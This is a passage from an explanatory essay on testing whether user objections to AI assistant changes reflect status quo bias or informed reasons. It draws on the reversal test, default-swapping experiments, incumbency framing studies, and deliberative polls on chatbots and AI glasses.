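For some texts, though, hiding the label would remove what the person objects to. Part of a condolence letter's value is that someone who knew the dead person sat down to write it, so learning that an AI wrote it changes what the reader has received. Authorship also matters for an eyewitness account, which is worth little if nobody saw the event.

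Moral advice falls in between. Someone who only wants arguments to think about can assess them without knowing the source, but someone choosing an adviser also has to consider future advice, and one acceptable answer is weak evidence that the next will be acceptable. According to the title of the Kent study, people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to judge actions by their overall consequences. Participants also had less trust in utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI, especially when the advice involved direct harm to someone. If participants are right about how AI advisers reason, they have grounds to trust one less even when its advice today matches a human adviser's. Everett comments in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses,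 as well as on its accuracy.

That expectation is partly a factual claim, so the developer can test it by giving the AI a range of dilemmas and showing people the results. The developer can also ask them, "If an AI and a person would always give you the same advice, would you still care which one you were talking to, and why?" Raters who were worried about future advice should say no, while those who want an adviser who has lived through hard choices will still say yes.

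A blind test measures how much of an objection depends on the source. It does not entitle the developer to hide the AI's authorship from users in either case. Users may still want to know the source, and some will have good reason to.

### Technologies older than the person judging them

People may also judge a technology by whether they remember life without it. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, ran four studies with 2,454 US adults. In the first, participants read about aerogel, a real but little-known material. Some read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, others that it was invented 15 years after. Both groups read that it was now widely used, then rated its effect on society from −3 to 3. Those who read that it was invented before they were born rated it more favourably. In the other studies, how old participants were when a technology appeared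 strongly predicted their attitude to it.

If people simply preferred older technologies, whatever their own age, older participants should have rated aerogel higher, because a 60-year-old in either group saw a date 30 years earlier than a 30-year-old did. In Sarah Wu's (2025) *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, however, participants' age had almost no relation to their ratings.

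However, her replication didn't find the main effect either. The 396 participants gave aerogel an average of 1.15 if they thought it was older than they were and 1.04 if they thought it was newer. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 in the original, and was not statistically significant. The plausible range was −0.10 to 0.30, so the original effect could still be real. About one in six participants had already heard of aerogel, and some may not have believed the date. On this evidence, a developer shouldn't assume that people dislike a new AI system because they remember life without one.

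Even a reliable effect wouldn't have to be a bias. For any one participant, the two invention dates were 30 years apart. Thirty more years of wide use without a known disaster is some evidence that a material is safe, and someone who knows nothing else about aerogel might sensibly take it into account. A long record without a known disaster is likewise some evidence that an assistant is safe.

### What exposure teaches people

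*When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people accept computers in roles where they have already encountered them. Participants said whether people or computers should make each of 18 kinds of decision, from criminal sentencing to choosing advertisements. In one survey, people who knew more about computers making a particular decision were more willing to leave it to computers in 16 of the 18 cases. In the next survey, this held in only 7. Neither personality measures nor age consistently predicted the answers.

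To test whether exposure was the cause, Kramer and colleagues had 177 people read one of several versions of an article about kidney exchanges, which match patients with donors they don't know. Everyone read that either people or computers could run an exchange. Some also read that computers already did so in some places, some that computers were believed to have higher success rates, and some read both. Across all versions, preferences moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale.

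The article without either statement shifted people's preferences, which looks like mere exposure. Adding both statements shifted them more, so people were also responding to evidence. But adding only one statement had less effect than adding neither. Kramer and colleagues suspected that a single piece of evidence made readers wonder about the missing piece. In a further experiment, imagining a trusted authority saying that computers already coordinated exchanges moved people's preferences 0.78 points towards computers. When people imagined the authority also saying that nobody yet had enough data to compare success rates, preferences moved 0.29 points towards humans.

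If familiarity alone had driven the ratings, that addition should have made little difference. People seem to have taken current use as a sign that the system worked, and became warier once they heard that no one could confirm it. Their growing acceptance therefore rested partly on an inference, which can be reasonable. But this also means that a company could make people more comfortable with an AI system just by deploying it widely, whether or not it works.

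### Why an objection fades

None of these studies followed people through weeks of using a system. Reading an article about kidney exchanges doesn't give someone experience with one, so a developer who wants to know whether objections change during use will have to run a trial.

In such a trial, the developer randomly assigns some users to the doubting assistant, leaves others with the old one for about a month, and asks both groups for their views every week. The group that keeps the old assistant shows how far opinions would have moved anyway. The developer also has to count the people who leave. If 40 of 100 users object at first and 20 of those 40 quit, the share of objectors falls from 40% to 25% of the remaining users, even though nobody has changed their mind.

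Users who stay may complain less over time for several reasons. They may have learned something that answers their objection. They may have become habituated, so that repetition has weakened their reaction without giving them any new reason to change their minds. Or they may be resigned, objecting as much as ever but no longer saying so because they don't expect it to change anything. A fall in complaints is consistent with any of these, so the developer needs to ask users why they stopped complaining.

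| Question | Learning | Habituation | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you know about the hedges now that you didn't in the first week? | "They're usually on the parts I need to check." | "Nothing, really." | "That they're here to stay." |
| Did the last answer you read contain a hedge? | Remembers, and used it | Often can't say | Remembers, with irritation |
| Would you take the old assistant back tomorrow if it cost you no effort? | No, and can say why | Doesn't much mind | Yes |
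| Why did you stop reporting the problem? | "It wasn't a problem after all." | "I stopped noticing." | "Nobody answered." |

The developer can check these answers against users' behaviour by showing them some AI responses with well-placed hedges and some with hedges in the wrong places. A user who has learned what the hedges mean should accept the first kind and complain about the second. A habituated user may ignore the hedges in both, and a resigned user will probably say they dislike both if asked. The trivia game from the study by Zhou and colleagues would also work, since players who have learned to interpret the hedges should score higher than they did in the first week.

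Asking people whether they would take the old assistant back is an imperfect test, because after a month the doubting assistant is the current one and some people will keep it for that reason alone. Swapping which assistant counts as current is a separate test. People may also hide their resignation if they think the company is checking whether they have adapted, so it helps if someone outside the company asks.

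Only learning gives the developer a reason to think that the original objection has been answered. Habituation doesn't answer it, because a user who has stopped noticing misplaced hedges is no better informed by them than she was in the first week. She has only lost the irritation that made her report them. When an assistant expresses doubt, habituation can even defeat the purpose, because a warning doesn't protect users who no longer notice it. Resignation is arguably worse than an open complaint, since the problem remains and the developer no longer hears about it.

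Approval can fade too. Someone who welcomed the hedges in the first week may tire of them by the hundredth, and someone who loved a flattering assistant may grow bored of the praise or learn that it was undeserved. A developer who goes back only to the people who objected will count every objection that faded and miss the new ones from people who had approved.

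## Changing which option is the status quo

To expose a default-follower, someone who picks whichever option a developer presents as the current one, the developer has to change which option that is rather than repeat the question. A thought experiment can do this by asking the person about the opposite change, and a real experiment can do it by giving different people different starting points.

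### Asking about the opposite change

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a thought experiment for a debate about human enhancement. Suppose a safe and affordable treatment could raise people's intelligence. Some critics think the long-term results would be bad overall, for example because people would get bored more easily or invent more dangerous weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most would presumably say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is better than a slightly higher or slightly lower one.

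Critics who hold that view need to explain why the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, where a small move either way makes things worse. Intelligence could have settled at many levels, and only a few of them can be local optimums, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present level were one of them. If the critics can't explain why it is, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

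The same questions apply to an AI assistant. Suppose that in 5% of conversations, an assistant tells users they seem to be wrong when they haven't asked. The developer tries raising this to 7%, and a user objects.

1. Ask her whether 3% would be better than 5%.
2. If she says yes, she wants less disagreement, and the present rate has no special hold on her.
3. If she says no, ask why 5% is better than both 3% and 7%.
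4. Check whether her reason supports 5% in particular. "I hate being contradicted" is a reason for less disagreement, and "I want to hear about my mistakes" is a reason for more. "Above 5% the extra corrections are mostly wrong, and below it real mistakes get through" would explain why she wants to stay.

Each person has to answer both questions. If 60% of users reject a 7% disagreement rate and 60% reject a 3% rate, as few as 20% may have rejected both, and the rest may simply want more or less disagreement.

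The changes should also be small. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum. For example, people can dislike both an assistant that never disagrees and one that disagrees in half of all conversations without having a status quo bias.

Some opponents of a change pass the reversal test easily. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, and he also seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children, so Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass. A user who thinks a machine should never contradict a person is in the same position, since she wants the rate of contradiction to be zero.

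The coincidence argument is also weaker for a product than for human intelligence. People who wanted an assistant that argued more may have switched to another one, so 5% could suit the remaining users quite well.

### "It was tuned"

A developer might defend the 5% rate by pointing out that engineers tuned it. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar defence of human traits, that evolution would already have found the best level. They accept this for the ratio of heart size to body size but give four reasons why it fails for intelligence, each of which has a counterpart for the assistant.

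| Problem with relying on evolution | Similar problem with the 5% rate |
|---|---|
| The environment has changed. A sweet tooth helped when food was scarce. | Engineers tuned the rate on casual chat, and people now use the assistant to check contracts. |
| The costs have changed. Large brains use energy that used to be hard to get. | The old model was often wrong when it disagreed, and the new one seldom is. |
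| Evolution may never have hit on the better version. | Engineers tried only 1%, 5% and 20%. |
| Evolution favours reproduction, which isn't the same as a good life. | Engineers tuned the rate for approval, and people like assistants that agree with them. |

The last problem is probably the most common. If engineers chose the rate that earned the highest ratings, then 5% is a local optimum for approval, though not necessarily for anything else. A user who says that 5% feels right is giving the developer the same information that the ratings did.

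"It was tuned" is a good answer if the engineers tuned for the right thing. They might have tried several rates and, for each, counted the users' mistakes that went uncorrected and the assistant's corrections that were wrong. If 5% gave the best balance in a recent trial, someone who rejects both 3% and 7% can give that result as her reason.

### Switching costs, risk and reliance

People can also reject both changes because they think changing the rate isn't worth it, without claiming that the present rate is best. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior, for instance, but Bostrom and Ord think the cost of converting the United States might still exceed the benefit. They also wouldn't make everyone four inches taller, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people as they are and the extra height has no obvious advantage.

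For intelligence, they reply that the burden of changing comes once and the benefits are permanent. This reply is weaker for AI systems, because versions don't last long. If a user spends three hours rewriting her instructions for a new assistant that then saves her two minutes a week, she needs 90 weeks to recover that time. By then the developer may well have replaced the assistant again.

Risk is another reason to keep the status quo. Suppose the move to 7% has a 90% chance of doing good worth 1 unit and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 15. The expected result is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, so it makes sense to refuse even though the change would probably help. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty by itself favours neither side, since results can also be better than expected. Keeping the status quo is justified only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. With an assistant, the developer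 can also run a small trial and reverse it. A user who objects even to a trial among volunteers probably has a reason other than risk.

The third argument is about fairness to people who relied on the old state. Bostrom and Ord consider a related view in ethics, that we should benefit people who will exist whatever we decide but have no general duty to create better-off people in their place. Applied loosely to an assistant, this view would put existing users ahead of future ones. A teacher may have planned a term of debating exercises around an assistant that seldom interrupts, after the developer promised not to change it before the summer. Breaking that promise would wrong her even if 7% were better on average. The reversal test can't settle this objection, because it covers only judgements about overall consequences.

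Reliance supports giving the teacher notice or letting her keep the old setting, but it's no reason to give that setting to new users. The developer can therefore ask her what new users should get. If she says they should have 5% too, she has to give a reason other than her own plans.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a longer version of the test to take account of all these drawbacks at once. In their example, a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody intervenes. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then poison the water again to keep intelligence where it is.

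Almost nobody would say yes. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing a population that was never poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for enhancing that population is strong too. People judging what to do about the water have already taken into account the risks and the difficulties of adjusting, because they would face both in either case.

"Status quo" can mean the present level or whatever happens if nobody acts. The two normally go together, but the example separates them. People who take the therapy keep the present level, but if they later leave the water alone, they accept whatever happens without action.

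Suppose some flattering training data is about to lower the assistant's rate of disagreement from 5% to 3%. The developer adds an instruction that keeps the rate at 5%, and the user approves. A year later, the developer removes the flattering data. If the instruction stays, the rate will rise to 7%. Should the developer delete the instruction?

If she says no, she accepts the 7% she rejected when the developer first proposed it, and she has to explain why her answer changed. If she says yes, she is willing to act to keep 5%, so she isn't just favouring whatever happens if she does nothing. She may still be attached to the rate she is used to.

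This version is a weaker test than the original. People can refuse to poison the water for reasons unrelated to the ideal level of intelligence, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the distinction between acting and allowing may separate their two scenarios. Deleting an instruction harms nobody, so the user can agree to it much more easily.

### Keeping something because it exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it, which looks a lot like status quo bias. He argues that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and not only for the amount of value it contains. He also suggests that we should accept some things as given.

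Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes Cohen's essay, puts the position as a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of its replacement and Δ is the extra weight that the existing thing deserves, then

replace only if y − x > Δ

If x is 10 and Δ is 2, someone would reject a replacement worth 11 but accept one worth 13. Δ affects the choice in the same way as the extra penalty that status quo bias puts on switching, so either could explain why someone rejects the replacement worth 11.

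*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. A critic of enhancement could say that raising or lowering intelligence would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present ways of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the benefits of higher intelligence might still outweigh the loss. He illustrates the principle with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job has reason to regret the loss of his first children however good the new ones are.

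On this view, a person can reasonably prefer whichever of two options already exists, which is the pattern experimenters take as evidence of status quo bias.

Other philosophers dispute how widely the principle applies. Bader objects that the replacement also gains extra weight once it exists, so people ought to regret a change beforehand but be glad of it, or at least neutral, afterwards. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that many of Cohen's cases involve things with historical significance, which could itself be a source of value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems with two ways of justifying the principle and favours a third, object-affecting conservatism. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, develop Cohen's remarks into an argument against enhancement, but conclude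 that it provides no sweeping objection.

Whether the principle supports an objection to a change in an assistant depends on what would be lost. A 5% rate of disagreement hardly seems like something to cherish, but a character that a group of users has been writing stories with for three years might be.

Nebel opens with New Coke, which shows how a company can miss this kind of loss. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers revolted, and Nebel says they objected to losing the old formula, not to the taste of the new one. He doubts that Cohen's principle covers a soft drink, though he accepts that some people may have seen it as part of their culture. Either way, a blind taste test could not have detected the objection. A developer whose new assistant wins blind comparisons should still ask users what they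 would miss if the old one disappeared.

### What a failed test shows

A user who rejects both 3% and 7% and can't say why has failed the reversal test. This gives the developer reason to suspect bias and ask her to explain further, but it doesn't prove she is biased. Nebel calls the test a good but fallible guide and says failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for status quo bias. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify the burden of proof, that they overlook one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

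A person can fail the test because she can't put her reasons into words, as when an experienced teacher senses that more interruptions would spoil a discussion but can't say why 5% is about right. A biased person can also pass by quickly inventing reasons, as many people did in Wu's experiment when they defended answers they hadn't chosen.

Bostrom and Ord infer that if a judgement changes after the test, bias had affected the original judgement. That inference may be fair for a philosopher thinking alone, but a user might change her answer because she is tired of the questions or wants to please the person asking.

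The test also applies to people who welcome a change. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that critics of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias towards the new. The developer can ask someone who was pleased by the move from 5% to 7% whether she would have been equally pleased by a move from 7% to 5%. If she would, she probably just likes new things.

### Swapping the default

An experiment can test for status quo bias without relying on people to explain their objections well. The developer randomly divides people who have never used the assistant into two groups. One group starts with the old behaviour and can switch to the new one, and the other starts with the new behaviour and can switch to the old one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser varied the status quo in a similar way, but with hypothetical decisions. In this experiment, the developer can truthfully tell each group that its starting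 behaviour is the current setting on its accounts.

Suppose that 30% of people choose the new behaviour when the old one is the default, and 55% choose it when the new one is the default. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) gives a method for inferring people's preferences from such results. It starts with the people who went against the default. The 30% who switched to the new behaviour presumably want it whatever the default is, and the 45% who switched back to the old one presumably want that. The remaining 25% must be people who choose whichever option is the default.

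| | Old is the default | New is the default | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the new behaviour | New | New | 30% |
| Always chooses the old behaviour | Old | Old | 45% |
| Follows the default | Old | New | 25% |

Together, 75% of people choose consistently. The share of them who want the new behaviour is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 40%

so 60% of those with a consistent choice reject it. Nothing in the data shows what the default-followers would prefer. If none of them prefers the new behaviour, support in the whole group is 30%, and if all of them do, it is 55%. The true figure lies somewhere between.

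The table also helps to interpret an ordinary refusal. When the old behaviour is the default, 70% of people keep it, and 45 of those 70 percentage points are people who would choose it anyway, so about 64% of refusals don't depend on the default. When the new behaviour is the default, 55% of people keep it, and 25 of those 55 points are people who follow the default. In this case the default explains a larger share of acceptances (45%) than of refusals (36%).

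Estimating these figures precisely takes a fairly large sample. With 100 people in each group, the true value behind the 60% could plausibly be from 51% to 69%. With 400 in each, the range is 56% to 64%.

Goldin and Reck make four assumptions.

- The default doesn't change which option people want to end up with. This fails if users take the default as expert advice and want the new behaviour because the developer seems to recommend it.
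- The two groups differ only in their default. Random assignment takes care of this, apart from chance.
- People who would choose the same option under either default really do prefer it. This fails if some other bias affects both groups. Familiarity bias, for example, could make someone reject hedges whichever assistant she starts with, and the method would count that as her preference.
- The default never pushes anyone away. This fails if some users distrust the company and reject whatever it has set.

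The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose 10% of people always go against the default. They account for 10 points of the 30% and 10 points of the 45%, which leaves 20% who always want the new behaviour and 35% who always want the old one. Rejection among these consistent choosers is then 64%. If the developer can't put an upper bound on the share of people who always go against the default, 60% is only the minimum rejection rate among consistent choosers, and support in the whole group could be anywhere from 0% to 85%.

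### What default-followers would prefer

It's risky to assume that the default-followers are split 40 to 60 like everyone else, as Goldin and Reck show with data from a large US firm that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of employees opted in. Afterwards, 85.9% stayed in the plan rather than opting out. By the same method, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of those wanted to join.

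Demographic groups with more consistent choosers also contained more people who wanted the pension, so the default-followers were probably less likely to want it. When Goldin and Reck adjusted for pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 70.9% of the default-followers wanted to join. They got only 56.1% from a model in which people follow the default unless the choice matters enough to them. For the whole workforce, the two methods gave closer estimates, 75.0% and 69.2%.

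The developer can learn more by making it easier to choose. Suppose half of each group gets a button that switches between the two behaviours with one click. With the button, 38% choose the new behaviour when the old one is the default, and 48% do when the new one is. Consistent choosers rise from 75% to 90% of the total, and those who always choose the new behaviour rise from 30% to 38%. So of the 15% who stopped following the default, 8 points, or 53%, wanted the new behaviour, compared with 40% of the original consistent choosers. The possible range for the share of the whole group that prefers the new behaviour also narrows, to between 38% and 48%.

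This works only if the button affects whether people choose, without changing what they prefer. A demonstration of the new behaviour at its best would spoil the comparison.

### The status quo constant

Choice experiments deal with the status quo in another way. Participants choose between options with listed features, and researchers estimate how much each feature counts. When one option is what the participants already have, researchers can add a constant, k, to its score:

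score = value of the listed features + k if the option is the current one

The scores predict choices through the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. If two assistants have identical listed features and 62% of people pick the current one, then k, the score advantage of being the current assistant, is ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. Suppose an assistant's score rises by 0.1 for each percentage point drop in its error rate. The new assistant's error rate would then have to be about five percentage points lower than the current one's for people to choose the two equally often.

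A positive k can reflect status quo bias, but it also includes the effect of everything about the current option that the list leaves out. Users know which topics their assistant gets wrong, and they have instructions that work with it. They may not believe that the new one will perform as described. Some may choose the current option out of loyalty, or because the question is confusing and they want to move on.

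Bostrom and Ord describe a study in which California electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among those who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the first group's more reliable service. Status quo bias may well explain these choices, but customers who are used to power cuts may also already own generators, which would make reliable service worth less to them. The six combinations didn't include generators.

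Swapping which behaviour is current helps to split the formula's constant into two parts. Suppose the old and new behaviours have equally attractive listed features, and people choose the new one 30% of the time when the old one is current and 55% of the time when the new one is. On the formula's log-odds scale, these are −0.85 and +0.20. Half the distance between them, 0.52, is the effect of being the current option. The midpoint, −0.32, is a preference for the old behaviour that remains whichever one is current.

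A survey that always presented the old behaviour as current would have estimated k at 0.85, and about 62% of that would have come from the old behaviour being current. Without that effect, the model predicts that 42% of people would choose the new behaviour. This estimate is more precise than Goldin and Reck's range of 30% to 55%, but it assumes that being current adds the same amount to an option's score for everyone.

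The developer can break k down further by changing what the new option includes. If k shrinks when users can return to the old assistant within 30 days, part of it came from caution or distrust. If k shrinks when the developer offers to convert users' instructions, part of it came from the effort of switching.

### When the AI is the incumbent

In most real disputes, a person or an older method is the status quo and the AI is the new option, so what looks like aversion to AI may partly be aversion to new options. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) separated the two in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* by telling some participants that the algorithm was already the conventional choice.

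In the first of two experiments, 594 people in the United States read about a college that normally used either an admissions officer or an algorithm to review applications. They then read about a test in which one of the two had to pick out, from 100 old applications, the 30 students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. In the second experiment, 605 people read a similar story about a factory, where a human analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

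When the human was the incumbent, participants judged the algorithm's mistakes more harshly than identical human ones, by 0.78 points on a six-point scale for admissions and 0.69 for loudspeakers. When the algorithm was the incumbent, the gaps fell to 0.31 and 0.23. Participants also had to recommend either the human or the algorithm for the future, and changing the incumbent affected these recommendations much more. The table gives the share who still recommended whichever one had made the mistakes.

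| Scenario and incumbent | Recommended the human who erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, human incumbent | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithm incumbent | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, human incumbent | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm incumbent | 7% | 31% |

For admissions, the preference for the human disappeared. For loudspeakers it reversed.

Goldin and Reck's method also applies to these answers, because everyone had to choose one or the other. Counting everyone in the admissions experiment, 28% recommended the algorithm when the human was the incumbent and 51% when the algorithm was. This implies that about 23% chose whichever was the incumbent, and that 64% of the others wanted the human. In the loudspeaker experiment, about 33% chose whichever was the incumbent, and 57% of the others wanted the human. So incumbency explains a good deal of the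 resistance to the algorithm, but most people with a consistent choice still preferred the human.

Some of the incumbent's advantage, however, came from sensible reasoning rather than bias. Tariq and colleagues described the incumbent as having done the job for ten years, as the choice of 85% of the field, and as essential to the system around it. Ten years of use suggests that a method works tolerably well, and something essential is hard to replace. Taking these facts into account violates Goldin and Reck's first assumption, because they could change which option participants wanted. Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by telling every participant that both methods had been used for ten years at similar colleges and were equally easy to replace, and varying only which one this college used now.

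## Informing people and asking again

Participants in the experiments by Tariq and colleagues knew only what they had read in a short story, and people who reject a real AI system often know little more. A developer can give them the relevant facts, let them discuss these and then ask again. Objections based on missing or wrong information should weaken, while those with good reasons behind them should survive. However, somebody has to choose the facts, and that choice can decide the result.

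### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the best-known method, the deliberative poll. It has six steps.

1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public.
2. Everyone in the sample answers a first survey.
3. The organisers invite some of these people to deliberate. The others form a control group, which only answers the surveys.
4. Participants receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers check its balance beforehand.
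5. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions, which a panel of competing experts answers.
6. Both groups answer the survey again.

Fishkin directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several of these polls on AI with Meta and other companies. According to Democracy Technologies, no private company had previously initiated a deliberative poll about its own products. Participants in the 2023 poll on chatbots met for about three hours on each of two days. They talked in groups of 8 to 12 and then put questions to six experts. Software managed the queue to speak, prompted quiet members and intervened when someone was rude.

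The control group is necessary because opinions about AI shift with the news, and a first survey may be enough to set people thinking. The effect of deliberating is therefore

effect = participants' average change − control group's average change

### What a changed answer shows

| What happens to the objection | What this suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| It dissolves | It depended on missing or mistaken information | The briefing was one-sided, or people gave in to the group |
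| It survives | It depends on something the facts didn't refute | People didn't take in the briefing |
| It sharpens, so that more people object or they object to something more specific | People have worked out what they object to | The briefing dwelt on the dangers |

If someone drops an objection after a briefing, the objection wasn't informed. Organisers often take this as a sign of bias, but the person may have been cautious instead. An objection that persists is some evidence that it was informed, though habits can also persist after a briefing. The evidence is stronger if the person can restate the facts on the other side and explain why they don't change her mind.

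Totals can hide changes in individual answers. If 40% of people reject the doubting assistant both before and after a briefing, they may be the same people, or half of the original objectors may have changed their minds while an equal number of supporters began to object. The developer therefore needs to track each person's answers.

### Objections that sharpened and one that faded

The fullest published results come from four separate polls held in October 2023 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in the control groups (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the experience, even without telling that person. Opposition to this proposal grew in all four countries. The last three columns show changes in average support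 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Opposed before | Opposed after | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.6% | 56.9% | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 49.4% | 62.1% | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 36.2% | 47.2% | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 35.7% | 51.8% | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In the United States, people who never deliberated shifted more than a third as much as those who did. In Germany they shifted about half as much, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

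A related proposal would let chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could view and delete their history. Support rose from 67.3% to 78.0% in the United States and ended above 78% in the other three countries. This shows that participants objected to the secrecy rather than to the use of their conversations, which gives developers a specific problem to fix.

In Spain, opposition to making chatbots as humanlike as possible, provided users know they are talking to one, fell from 34.3% to 23.4%. Average support rose 0.70 points more than in the control group. The other three countries showed no significant effect on this question, so the briefing didn't push everyone the same way. The figures can't show whether the Spanish participants had learned a fact that answered their objection or had come to like the idea while talking about it.

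An average can also shift without objectors changing their minds. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 25.7% to 37.2% after deliberation, but opposition stayed at about 50%. "Don't know" answers fell from 13.3% to 4.6%. Judging by these totals, deliberation mostly helped undecided people make up their minds.

Some of this rise may have been a drift back towards normal, because German participants started 1.1 points less favourable to the proposal than the control group and finished closer to it. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly at the start on 13 of the 36 proposals. Across the four countries, only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more willing than most to change their minds.

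Some of the significant results could also be due to chance. With 36 proposals and the usual 5% threshold, about two per country would look significant even if deliberation had no effect. Spain had eleven and the United States had four, although the US result on secret use of past conversations met a stricter threshold.

### The 2025 forums

After the chatbot forum, Meta and the Stanford lab held one on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. It had nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with another 1,033 people in control groups (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

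In November 2025, 319 Americans deliberated about AI glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Under one proposal, the glasses would continuously process the wearer's surroundings and automatically select what to record. Participants considered this proposal both for the present and for a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses.

| View of always-on glasses | Now: before | Now: after | In ten years: before | In ten years: after |
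|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 16.2% |
| Don't know | 13.3% | 3.9% | 11.2% | 4.3% |

After deliberation, imagining such glasses as common made almost no difference to people's objections. It should have softened them if people objected mainly because the glasses are unfamiliar. People's guesses about their future reactions are weak evidence, but the participants' reasons also fit an informed objection. They worried about leaks of sensitive data and about bystanders who hadn't agreed to be recorded, and they were willing to make an exception for disabled people who need constant help interpreting their surroundings. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%, so they weren't turning against AI in general.

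The participants were still only partly informed. The share who could say what a chatbot "hallucination" is (a confident falsehood) rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. Only 13.4% could identify the data that language models use, hardly more than before. These gaps matter little for an objection about recording bystanders but would matter for one about accuracy. The lab also surveyed a control group but published only its starting answers, so some of the 18-point rise in opposition may have happened anyway.

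Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a second forum that month, with 503 participants from the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants supported AI agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Many of their objections therefore seem to be about control, and an approval step might answer them.

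Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a poll in October 2025 on Colorado's law regulating AI systems that make decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. With only 52 people in the Colorado group, a result of 50% could plausibly reflect a true figure anywhere from 36% to 64%.

### Consultations that ask without informing

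Developers have also collected opinions without giving people a briefing. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Tech Policy Press describes the aim as capturing the public's values. In this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through an online tool called Polis. The tool sorted them into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each proposal a consensus score. For each group, it calculated

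(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

and multiplied the results together. In large groups, this is close to multiplying the two shares of agreement. A proposal that 90% of one group and 20% of the other accept scores about 0.18, while one that 60% of both groups accept scores 0.36.

Anthropic used the high-scoring proposals to train a model and left out the divisive ones. Leaving them out prevents one group from imposing its principles on the other, but it also excludes any objection that only one group holds, however well that group understands the issue. Since nobody received a briefing, we can't tell from the votes which disagreements would have remained after one.

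In OpenAI's 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI looked for places where participants disagreed with the Model Spec and turned these into proposed changes. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected a few. One rejected proposal would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI thought could make mass targeting easier.

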